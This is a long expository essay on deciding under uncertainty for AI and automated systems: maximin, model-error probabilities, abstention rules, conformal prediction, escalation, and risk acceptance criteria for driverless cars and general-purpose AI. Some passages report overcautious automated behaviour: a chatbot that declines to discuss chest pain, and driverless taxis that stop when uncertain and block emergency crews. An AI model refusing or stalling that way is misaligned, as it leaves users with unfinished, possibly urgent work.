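The person could instead stick to the original plan and bet on black. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that they would then be reasoning from sunk costs. Suppose yellow wins only for people who have paid a fee in advance. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, a person who sticks to the plan will bet on black if they paid the fee and on red if they didn't, although the fee no longer affects what either bet can win.

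Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unclear. He is partly right, since a person who expects to make a choice tomorrow that looks bad today has a reason to avoid whatever would prompt it. The problem also disappears if the decision is made only once, on fixed evidence. But deployment is rarely like that, because developers keep testing and hospitals keep collecting results. A safety rule that could make either of them prefer to avoid new evidence needs an extra provision before anyone adopts it as standing policy. Critics of Buchak's theory have raised similar worries about free information and inconsistent plans.

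Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people avoid the black bet out of habit. In ordinary life, suspicion is sensible because somebody who offers a bet with unclear odds may have rigged it, and people carry that suspicion over to an urn that nobody has rigged. If that is right, caution about unclear odds is a mistake in the laboratory but often sensible in AI safety. People who want to misuse a model search for the inputs on which it fails, and a vendor may know more than the buyer about where a product does badly.

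### Harsanyi's case against maximin

The maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst outcome, is the minimax loss rule stated in terms of utility. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, criticized the philosopher John Rawls for building a theory of justice on it. Harsanyi argues that someone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. He also imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Death in a plane crash is worse than a bad job, so maximin requires the New Yorker to stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job.

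Harsanyi argues that maximin makes a decision depend entirely on an unlikely event, however unlikely it is. He grants that following maximin is sometimes sensible, but only when maximizing expected utility would lead to the same choice or one almost as good.

This refutes the bare minimax rule, but it is a much weaker objection to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which takes probabilities into account. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 1 more than the New York job, death costs 10,000, and the chance of a crash is between 0 and 1 in a million. The lowest expected gain from going is then about 0.99, so under their rule the New Yorker should fly. Their rule matches maximin only if the set C includes probabilities close to certainty for every disaster, and nobody who knows anything about aircraft would include such a high probability of a crash.

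Harsanyi's second example bears on worst-group training. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Giving priority to the worst-off person means treating the cancer patient, but Harsanyi thinks common sense and utilitarian ethics both favour treating the otherwise healthy one. Minimising the highest group loss can go wrong in the same way when no available model can help the worst-off group much.

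### Do the lifeboats defeat expected value?

Hansson objected that the analysis ruling out lifeboats on the unsinkable ship might itself be wrong. Engineers have long allowed for this kind of error. Designing a bridge for twice its maximum load protects against known variations in the steel, and also against imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing and the designer's own mistakes. Even the known variations are hard to quantify, because test data on materials often fit two different probability curves equally well, and the curves can differ enormously in the tails.

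Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the possibility of error into the calculation. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A risk report estimates only P(X given A), the chance of failure if its model is right. Suppose a model gives a failure chance of 1 in a billion, but has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the failure chance is 1 in 1,000. The case where the model is wrong contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall chance of failure. The case where it is right adds almost nothing, so the overall chance is about ten thousand times the model's figure. Refining the model until it gives 1 in a trillion would barely change the total.

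Nobody can measure the two inputs to the second term precisely, so it helps to vary them:

| Chance the model is wrong | Failure chance if wrong: 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Every figure in the table is at least a hundred times the model's own. Error rates of this size are realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a safety argument for a particle collider that put the chance of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the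 collider had run for five years, two researchers did find a flaw, though their corrected estimate was even lower than the original.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later collider below 1 in 10⁴⁰. A figure that small gives little information about the actual danger, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is much larger. Likewise, a proof that a neural network cannot fail within stated limits gives a failure chance of zero only if the verifier works and the limits hold.

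A second argument for safety reduces the chance of error. If two arguments are independent and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the overall chance in the example falls to about 1 in 10 million. But the arguments may not be independent, since two teams that share data or training may make the same mistake.

Ord and colleagues share Hansson's doubt that any argument can fully allow for its own possible error, but they point out that this doubt has a limited effect. In their example, allowing for error raises a report's estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that this correction is misguided should still estimate about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

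So the lifeboat example shows that expected value can mislead when an analyst takes a model's output as the final probability. In the earlier figures for the ship, allowing for error made sinking a hundred times as likely, which cuts the cost of lifeboats from over 1,000 million dollars per life saved to over 10 million. Whether the argument also applies to more careful uses of expected value depends on how sensitive the decision is to the inputs. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the chance of disaster is at least 1 in a million, eight of the nine figures in the table justify it, and analysts don't need to agree on the inputs. If it is worth its cost only when the chance is at least 1 in 10,000, just three do. In that case, an analyst who picks one figure is presenting a guess as a result, and Hansson has good reason to want the engineer's judgement stated separately.

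### Where the two sides agree

People can reasonably disagree about whether a decision-maker needs a single probability for every unknown, and about whether caution belongs in the utilities or in a separate attitude to risk. Neither dispute is a reason to measure safety by average prediction error. Expected utility, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and Buchak's rule all start from numbers for how good or bad each outcome is for people. A loss that counts a missed emergency the same as an unnecessary appointment gives all three the wrong numbers, and a developer can correct it without taking a side in either dispute.

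Both sides can also use expected value as a minimum test. Ord and colleagues avoid the dispute over risk aversion by noting that, on either view, a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss. If costs are assessed honestly and model error is allowed for, a cautious rule will join expected value in rejecting any new system with a higher expected loss than an alternative whose results are predictable. The two sides disagree about systems like Q, which narrowly pass that test on an estimate that could be wrong.

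## When should a system abstain or take the cautious action?

If System Q's severe failures mostly occur on scans where its confidence is low, a hospital choosing between Systems P and Q can send those scans to a doctor and let Q handle the rest. This helps only if Q's confidence separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, and if the doctor does better on the referred cases than Q would have.

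### Chow's rule

In 1970 Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain. Suppose an error costs L, a referral costs c, and r(x) is the probability that the model's answer to input x is wrong. Answering then has an expected cost of r(x) × L, and abstaining costs c, so the model should abstain when

r(x) > c/L

If an error is five times as bad as a referral, the model should answer only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability above 80% doesn't matter, since the model should answer at both 88% and 96%.

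When some errors are worse than others, each answer needs its own cut-off. Let p be the probability of sepsis, and suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a missed case, 5 to a false alarm and 2 to a referral. The model should answer "healthy" if 100p is below 2, so when p is below 2%. It should answer "sepsis" if 5(1 − p) is below 2, so when p is above 60%. Between 2% and 60%, it should refer the patient to a doctor.

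A hospital may find it hard to measure lives and doctors' hours on one scale. It could instead set a limit on the error rate and seek as many automatic answers as possible, or fix the number of automatic answers and seek the lowest error rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that, with a single scale or either alternative, the best policy is to refer the cases with the highest expected loss, and only the cut-off differs.

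The weakness of Chow's rule is that the developer has to estimate r(x). *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities contain significant errors. For example, the simple classifier that was 99.995% confident about a case far from all its training data would never refer that case.

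### The risk–coverage curve

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases. Suppose a hospital's model reads 10,000 scans and makes 200 errors. The hospital sorts the scans by the model's confidence and refers those with the lowest confidence first.

| Scans the model answers | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk | Extra referrals per error removed |
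|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 200 | 2.0% | – |
| 9,500 | 95% | 100 | 1.1% | 5 |
| 8,000 | 80% | 40 | 0.5% | 25 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 10 | 0.2% | 100 |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. If an error is 30 times as bad as a referral, the hospital should stop referring scans at 80% coverage, because the next 3,000 referrals would remove only one error per 100 referrals. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 2.0%, and referring scans would not make the remaining answers more reliable.

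Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage, which is more useful to a hospital that knows how many scans its doctors have time to read.

The curve doesn't show what happens to the referred scans. At 80% coverage the doctors receive 2,000 scans, and the model would have misread 160 of them, or 8%. The referrals reduce the total number of errors only if the doctors misread fewer than 8%, which isn't certain, since scans that are hard for the model may be hard for people too. The 40 remaining errors are ones the model made with high confidence. If Q's severe failures are also high-confidence errors, referring the low-confidence scans will barely reduce them, and checking whether they are would take about as many test cases as measuring Q's failure rate.

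### Conformal prediction

A model can also respond to uncertainty by giving a list of possible answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains split conformal prediction, the most widely used way to build such lists. The developer sets aside n calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used in training, and chooses an acceptable miss rate α.

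1. For each calibration case, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounding up. Call it q.
3. For a new case, list every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration patients and an α of 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the list includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient probabilities of 95% for "healthy", 4% for "flu" and 1% for "sepsis", the list contains only "healthy". If the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, the list contains all three labels. The hospital might refer any patient whose list has more than one label.

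The method works because the new patient's score is equally likely to fall in any position among the 100 scores, provided all 100 patients come independently from the same distribution. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the list contains the correct label. This holds even for a bad model, though a bad model will produce long lists.

The 90% is an average over patients and over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With a particular set of 99, the true figure is typically about 3 percentage points from 90%. The averaging over patients matters more, because if 1% of patients have sepsis, lists that never include sepsis can still contain the correct label for 99% of patients. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that lists built with the simple score above tend to contain the correct label too rarely for hard subgroups and too often for easy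 ones, and they describe other scores that reduce the problem.

A developer can calibrate on septic patients separately, so that the guarantee applies to them as a group. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) discusses several versions of this. But the position in step 2 must not exceed n, so the calibration set needs at least 1/α − 1 cases. A guarantee of missing at most 1% of sepsis cases requires at least 99 septic patients, and a guarantee of missing at most one in a million requires 999,999. With fewer, the system must list every label to keep the guarantee. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that, without assumptions about the distribution, the developer cannot keep dividing patients into smaller groups until each patient has a personal guarantee.

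### Conformal risk control

A list that omits the correct label counts as one miss, however serious the omission. Conformal risk control extends the method to other losses. The system needs a setting λ that makes it more cautious, such as how readily it marks part of a scan as a possible tumour, and the loss could be the share of tumour tissue it leaves unmarked. The developer picks the least cautious λ for which

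[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B]/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss. In effect, the developer adds one imaginary case that goes as badly as possible. The expected loss on the next real case is then at most α. With 999 calibration scans, a B of 1 and an α of 5%, the scans' losses may add up to at most 49. Severe failures make this much more demanding. If B is 4,000, as for System Q, holding the expected loss to 0.010 takes about 400,000 calibration cases even if none of them shows any loss.

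*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) states the key assumption that more caution never increases the loss on any case. If that fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, as *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows with a counterexample. Selective risk violates this assumption because abstaining on a correct answer raises the error rate among the remaining answers. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the assumption with a weaker one, stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one case hardly affects the results of the chosen setting.

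### From a list to an action

A doctor with a list of possible conditions still has to choose a treatment. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) considers a decision-maker who wants a lower bound on the utility in each case. The bound may vary from patient to patient, but the actual utility must meet it in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases. Subject to that constraint, the decision-maker wants the average bound to be as high as possible. This is a version of value at risk, stated for utility instead of loss.

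They prove that the best policy for this goal is to build a suitable list of possible conditions for each patient and then take the action whose worst outcome over that list is best. Any policy that meets the requirement defines such a list for each patient, made up of the conditions under which the policy's action would reach its floor. The list contains the true condition whenever the floor holds, which is at least a fraction 1 − α of the time. Choosing the action with the best worst outcome over the list therefore guarantees at least the same floor. A decision-maker with this goal loses nothing by working from lists, as long as the lists are designed for it.

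The utilities below come from their experiment on chest X-rays. Suppose the model gives one patient a 70% chance of being normal, 25% of COVID-19, 3% of pneumonia and 2% of another lung opacity, and the patient's list is "normal or COVID-19".

| Action | Normal | COVID-19 | Pneumonia | Other opacity | Expected utility | Worst outcome on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7.02 | 0 |
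| Antibiotics | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 2.53 | 2 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 4.07 | 2 |
| More tests | 4 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 5.21 | 4 |

Maximising expected utility means sending the patient home, while the cautious rule means ordering more tests. A defender of expected utility would again say that the utilities are wrong. Expected utility would also favour testing if leaving a COVID-19 patient untreated had a utility below about −7 instead of 0. Kiyani and colleagues constructed the table with the help of an AI system, so its numbers are open to dispute.

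In the experiment, maximising expected utility led to no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Risk-Averse Calibration, the method introduced in the same paper, reduced this to below 10% with α set to 2%, while average utility fell by less than 5%. It also achieved higher average utility than other methods that choose actions from lists. In a second test, on film recommendations, it recommended 75% fewer bad films, and average utility fell by 15%.

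The 60% figure is probably due in large part to a weak model. With these utilities, taking no action can beat ordering more tests only if the chance of a normal scan is above 54%, so the model's calibrated forecasts must have rated most of the COVID-19 scans as probably normal. With a better model, a cautious rule would have fewer errors to correct. The test scans were also a random part of the same database as the calibration scans, so the experiment doesn't test how the method performs in a new hospital.

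The floor has two further weaknesses. Like any value at risk, it does not measure how bad outcomes get in the remaining fraction α of cases. The method also determines which cases those are, and because it maximises the average floor, it gives the least protection to patients for whom protection would reduce utility the most. Kiyani and colleagues note that the theory extends to guarantees for specified groups, but they tested only the average version.

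### Abstaining when the cases change

All these guarantees require the calibration cases to come from the same distribution as the deployment cases. Otherwise coverage can fall by as much as δ, the earlier measure of the gap between the two distributions, so a 90% guarantee becomes 85% when δ is 0.05. If a model has no label for poisoning, its list for a poisoned patient will never include the correct diagnosis, and the list may be short enough to look reassuring.

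Abstention can fail in the same situations as the model. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested abstention on simulated shifts and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, accuracy for any given share of cases answered fell further below what a perfect ranking of the cases would achieve, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports that abstention thresholds for language-model decisions missed their risk targets in some of 27 tests under shift.

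A guarantee that holds after a shift in the data requires assumptions about that shift. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) assumes that the relation between inputs and losses stays the same and that no kind of input becomes more than k times as common, where k is the bound introduced earlier. The first assumption would fail if a hospital changed its definition of sepsis. The paper doesn't count it as a success when a system escalates every case. A valid guarantee is also not always useful, because prediction intervals can become too wide to inform a decision, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) observes.

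Another approach is to watch for unfamiliar inputs while the system runs. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use a detector that flags images unlike the training data, and estimate from its flags how accurate the main model currently is. If the detector flags a share t of recent images, catches a share a of the unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags a share b of the familiar ones, the estimated share of unfamiliar images is

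(t − b)/(a − b)

Suppose a detector flags 30% of images, catches 80% of unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. The estimated share of unfamiliar images is then (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 29%. On wildlife photographs, one model was right about 91% of images from familiar cameras and 31% of those from unfamiliar ones. With this mix of images, its accuracy would be about 74%, which can be estimated without labeling any new images.

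In simulated image streams, the estimates were typically wrong by 1 to 10 percentage points. They were much better than the ordinary test accuracy when unfamiliar images were common, but usually no better when such images were rare. Most of the tests assumed unfamiliar images arrive in whole batches, and errors were much larger for mixed batches. The detectors' accuracy also varied a good deal. One detector was 89% accurate on the wildlife photographs but 54% on a collection of household objects, where guessing would score 50%.

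The monitor also relies on an estimate of the model's accuracy on unfamiliar images, which can vary widely between collections. A model that outlines polyps (growths in the bowel) succeeded on 71% and 74% of images in two outside collections but on 33% in a third. A hospital that calibrated its monitor on either of the first two would badly overestimate the model's accuracy on images like those in the third.

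Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues put illustrative costs on the polyp example. An examination costs $635, a missed polyp adds $6,100, and having a clinician check every case brings the cost to about $1,925 per patient. By Chow's rule, a clinician should step in when the chance of a miss exceeds (1,925 − 635)/6,100, or 21%. Without the detector, the system became more expensive than having a clinician check every case when about 40% of the images were unfamiliar. Adding the detector raised that share to about 90%. The $6,100 appears to cover medical costs alone, and including the harm to patients would lower the 21% threshold.

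### Escalation in language-model systems

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) lists several things a chatbot can do besides answering or staying silent, such as asking for missing information, looking up another source, calling a stronger model, passing the request to a person or blocking an irreversible action. Its framework evaluates the whole policy for choosing among these actions, because the cheapest model may not give the cheapest system. If a small model costs 1 cent per request and sends 20% of requests to a reviewer at $5 each, the average cost is $1.01 per request. A larger model that costs 10 cents per request and sends 5% to the reviewer would average $0.35.

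For harms with a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund, the framework adds the expected cost to these figures. For severe harms, such as a serious clinical error, it instead sets a limit on their probability, and savings elsewhere cannot justify exceeding that limit. Abbas and colleagues want the limits to hold for each affected group as well as on average.

RADE is a conceptual framework presented without experiments, so nobody yet knows whether it leads to safer systems. By the rule of three, showing that a chatbot stays within a limit of one unauthorised action per million requests would also take three million requests with no such action.

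### Reviewers and the cost of stopping

Escalation moves work to people with limited attention. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that both experts and novices rely too much on automated suggestions. In the example with 10,000 scans, the doctors receive 2,000, and the system's suggestions are wrong for 160 of them. If the doctors see the suggestions and accept half of the wrong ones, 80 errors remain, and the hospital has at least 120 errors in total instead of the 40 on the risk–coverage curve.

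More referrals could make this worse. The model is right on 99% of the next 3,000 scans, so a doctor who agrees with it all day may stop looking closely. By contrast, most patients flagged by the second Epic sepsis model did not have sepsis, so staff may learn to dismiss its alerts.

Doctors' independent reading of scans is worth protecting because it can catch what a model misses. In Dublin, the radiologists reported 11 clots that the tool had missed, and a radiologist who opened only the flagged scans would have found none of them. A hospital can ask doctors to record their own reading before they see the model's, although this takes longer. It can also slip scans with known answers into the queue to measure how many wrong suggestions its doctors accept.

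Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every referral, but that loss can vary as much as the loss from an error. When no radiologist is on duty overnight, a referral may delay treatment for hours. A driverless car that stops when it is unsure can block an ambulance. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, doing nothing was potentially more harmful than using any of the models. The cut-off should therefore be c(x)/L(x), where c(x) is the loss from referring case x and L(x) is the loss from an error on that case.

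The operator may not notice the downside of abstaining because, as Abbas and colleagues observe, the user has to take on the unfinished work. If a chatbot declines to discuss chest pain, a test would record no error, but the user still has to decide whether to wait until Monday to see a doctor. If a heart attack is a possible cause, telling the user to get urgent care has the best worst-case outcome.

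## How much risk do regulators and developers accept?

Referring doubtful cases to a doctor doesn't prevent every severe failure, because System Q will misread some scans with high confidence and the doctor will misread others. Engineers and regulators therefore try to decide in advance how many failures are acceptable by setting an acceptance criterion, a rule a system must meet before anyone may deploy it. Many of these criteria start from expected harm and then restrict who may bear it or how it may occur.

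### Criteria from older industries

British employers must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A 1949 court ruling about the death of a coal miner established that they must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose each of Q's severe failures kills a patient, so Q causes one death a year on average. Suppose also that a second check on certain scans would prevent half of these deaths. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the check is worth £1 million a year, and someone maximising expected value would pay up to that amount. If the regulator sets gross disproportion at three times the benefit, the hospital must pay up to £3 million a year. ALARP also obliges the hospital to look for such a check, which it would have no reason to do if it only compared the averages of P and Q.

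The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, sets outer limits on this calculation. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as normally intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. It also proposes that a single major industrial site should have an accident killing 50 or more people no more than once in 5,000 years. Q's one death a year can fall within or exceed these limits, depending on how the risk is spread across people and whether many die in the same accident.

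| How Q's deaths occur | Expected deaths per year | Highest individual risk per year | Accidents with 50 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, spread evenly over 1,000,000 patients | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | none |
| One at a time, all among 5,000 patients with a rare condition | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | none |
| 100 at once from a shared fault, once a century | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | once in 100 years |

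Q fails the individual limit if all the deaths are among patients with the rare condition. It fails the limit on large accidents if the deaths come from the shared fault, which occurs 50 times more often than that limit allows.

For sites that handle dangerous chemicals, Dutch authorities use a curve instead of a single point. If F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, their guideline is

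F(N) ≤ 0.001/N²

The Dutch guideline allows an accident with 10 or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. Accidents with ten times as many deaths must therefore be a hundred times rarer, whereas a limit on expected deaths would require them to be only ten times rarer. At 50 deaths, the Dutch guideline is 500 times stricter than the British limit. The two figures have different legal roles, but such a wide gap suggests that aversion to large accidents is a political choice more than a technical finding.

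*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) lists ALARP and two criteria used by railway engineers among those available for automated vehicles. GAMAB, from the French for "generally at least as good as", requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than a comparable existing one. Nobody has to set a tolerable level of risk, but GAMAB only works if a comparable system exists, and it allows worse results for some people to be offset by better results for others. Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) limits individual risk. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, about 1 in 5,000 a year, and allows a new technology to add about 5% to that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

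Car makers work to a vaguer standard, the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Manufacturers usually list the hazards and reduce each one until none is unreasonable by itself. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require manufacturers to add the hazards up. A thousand hazards that each kill someone once every billion hours would together kill someone once every million hours. UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends calculating the total risk.

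ISO 26262 also does not state how much risk remains after a manufacturer has followed it. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues explain in *Risk Management Core* (2024) that engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it, and whether a driver or someone else could control it. The standard then prescribes measures for each rating without quantifying their effect. This worked for ordinary cars because a human driver could step in. For automated driving systems, a 2022 EU regulation requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria. Its example is one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles an hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the American human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

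### Positive risk balance

Driverless car companies most often cite the criterion of a positive risk balance, meaning that their cars cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, note that people usually state it in terms of deaths, though injuries and the distribution of risk matter too. The comparison depends heavily on which human drivers are included. Suppose drunk drivers cover 1% of the miles and cause 30% of the deaths. The other drivers then have a death rate per mile of 0.70/0.99, or 71%, of the average, so a driverless car needs a death rate 29% below the average to match a sober driver.

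No company can establish this balance before deployment, because the test would take too many miles of driving. Koopman and Wagner would let a company deploy on a reasonable expectation of safety, provided it has tested as far as practicable, engineered the system rigorously and committed to monitoring it. The company must also investigate near misses and fix their causes without waiting for fatal crashes to accumulate. They call this a positive trust balance. This approach seems more realistic than demanding proof, but other road users bear the remaining uncertainty, and their protection depends on the company acting on evidence that its own product is unsafe.

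Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, think even a proven positive risk balance is not enough. In one of their hypothetical cases, total road deaths halve but pedestrian deaths double. If human drivers had killed 100 people, 20 of them pedestrians, the new system would kill 50 people, 40 of them pedestrians. The risk balance would be positive even though 20 more pedestrians would die.

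Risk can also move between people in less obvious ways. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a patent that describes a car travelling between a large truck and a small car. The car minimises expected harm by keeping further from the truck, where a crash would be worse, and so closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without anyone's consent. Goodall still favours calculating risks this way because the calculation can be inspected and always yields an action. He suggests that the public might accept the result if companies explained how they apportion risk.

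A car can also drive negligently while lowering total harm. US regulators oversaw a recall of a Tesla system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions and so improve safety overall. They expect people would still consider the risk unreasonable, because the company had automated a breach of traffic law. They also expect that the company could be liable for negligence if a car hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect.

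Other harms hardly appear in crash statistics. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 incidents of driverless taxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. None of them definitively harmed anyone, but people can die when a fire crew is delayed, and a car that stops when its software is uncertain may lower its own crash risk while delaying the crew. Eleven of the 74 incidents happened near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. The district also has some of the busiest emergency services in the country, so the count alone does not show that the cars behaved worse there. Elsewhere in the city, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and stranded a line of driverless taxis on a street. This was a common-cause failure (several failures with one shared cause), and an earthquake could produce a much larger one.

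Koopman and Widen therefore define safety as meeting a set of constraints, one of which may be a positive risk balance. In the notation for expected risk, part of their proposal could be written as

R(h) ≤ R(human), and R_g(h) ≤ c_g for every group g

where c_g is the most risk the system may impose on group g. Further constraints would cover behaviour, such as getting out of a fire engine's way whatever the car's software estimates about the risk of a collision.

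The obvious reply is that refusing a net reduction in deaths lets more people die. In the pedestrian example, a regulator who blocks the system saves 20 pedestrians and lets 70 other people die. Goodall's preference for a method that always gives an answer also supports this reply, because a list of constraints can rule out every option. The reply is strong if this is the only version of the system available and the 50% reduction is well established. It is much weaker in the stop sign example, because a company can change the software to stop fully and keep nearly all of the benefit. The reply also assumes that the calculation includes delayed ambulances and passengers who switch from buses and trains, which are safer than cars.

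In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) agree that harm should cover more than injury, but think Koopman and Widen could have included these other harms using existing definitions of risk. They also count mobility among the things people value. A car that avoids every risk by hardly moving would fail its users, so a standard that demands zero risk would keep the technology off the road.

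### What driving law requires

German rules come close to that demand in places. Nolte and colleagues quote a requirement that automated vehicles not endanger life and limb, which would prohibit them if taken literally. Another provision of the same regulation allows the ordinary level of risk in local traffic, and a third requires more safety than human drivers provide. UN and EU rules are more consistent and define a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

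Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that this is a higher standard than the average driver, who may be tired or distracted. The Act also requires the government's safety principles to aim for better road safety overall, so it combines a positive risk balance with a standard for the individual vehicle.

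The government published a draft of those principles on 17 June 2026. According to National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026), there are ten, and several correspond to Koopman and Widen's objections. Vehicles should obey traffic law, respond safely to the emergency services and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A system that doubled pedestrian deaths would presumably fail this last requirement, however many other lives it saved. Data on human drivers used for comparison should come from similar places and circumstances, so a company could not judge a car that drives only in cities against a national average.

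The draft sets no numerical targets, so officials will have to decide how large an increase is disproportionate. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), the industry body techUK welcomed the lack of targets but asked for more guidance. Clinch and Chamberlayne want firmer wording, because a vehicle that must only "seek to" minimise risk, or "be considerate around" children and cyclists, might satisfy the text while falling short of a careful driver.

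The UK's proposed safety principles for automated vehicles would apply both when the government authorises a vehicle and when it reviews the whole fleet each year (Mondaq, *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*). Parliament still has to approve them. The full system is due in the second half of 2027, but companies joining the current pilot scheme must already show that their driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver (Mondaq, *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*).

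American regulators come closest to judging one behaviour at a time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration looks for a defect, or a pattern of incidents, that creates an unreasonable risk, and Koopman and Widen say it has not historically considered a vehicle's net risk balance. The agency investigated one driver-assistance system over at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, in which 15 people were injured and one died. The eventual recall was based on that pattern because nobody had identified a single reproducible fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars, even though its overall injury rate was low, because some had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. California's freeway ban in November 2026 also concerned one kind of behaviour, entering construction zones.

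### Capability thresholds for general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI has no equivalent of deaths per mile, and no human does the same job at the same scale. Developers have mostly turned to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could create new ways of causing severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

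A capability threshold limits only part of the risk. Suppose people make a attempts a year to misuse a model, each gets past the safeguards with probability s, the model's help then raises the chance of a disaster by c, and a disaster kills H people. The expected number of extra deaths per year is

a × s × c × H

With 1,000 attempts a year, s = 1%, c = 0.1% and H = 1,000, the expected number of deaths is 10 a year. If attempts grow tenfold, it rises to 100, even though the model has the same capabilities and has crossed no threshold.

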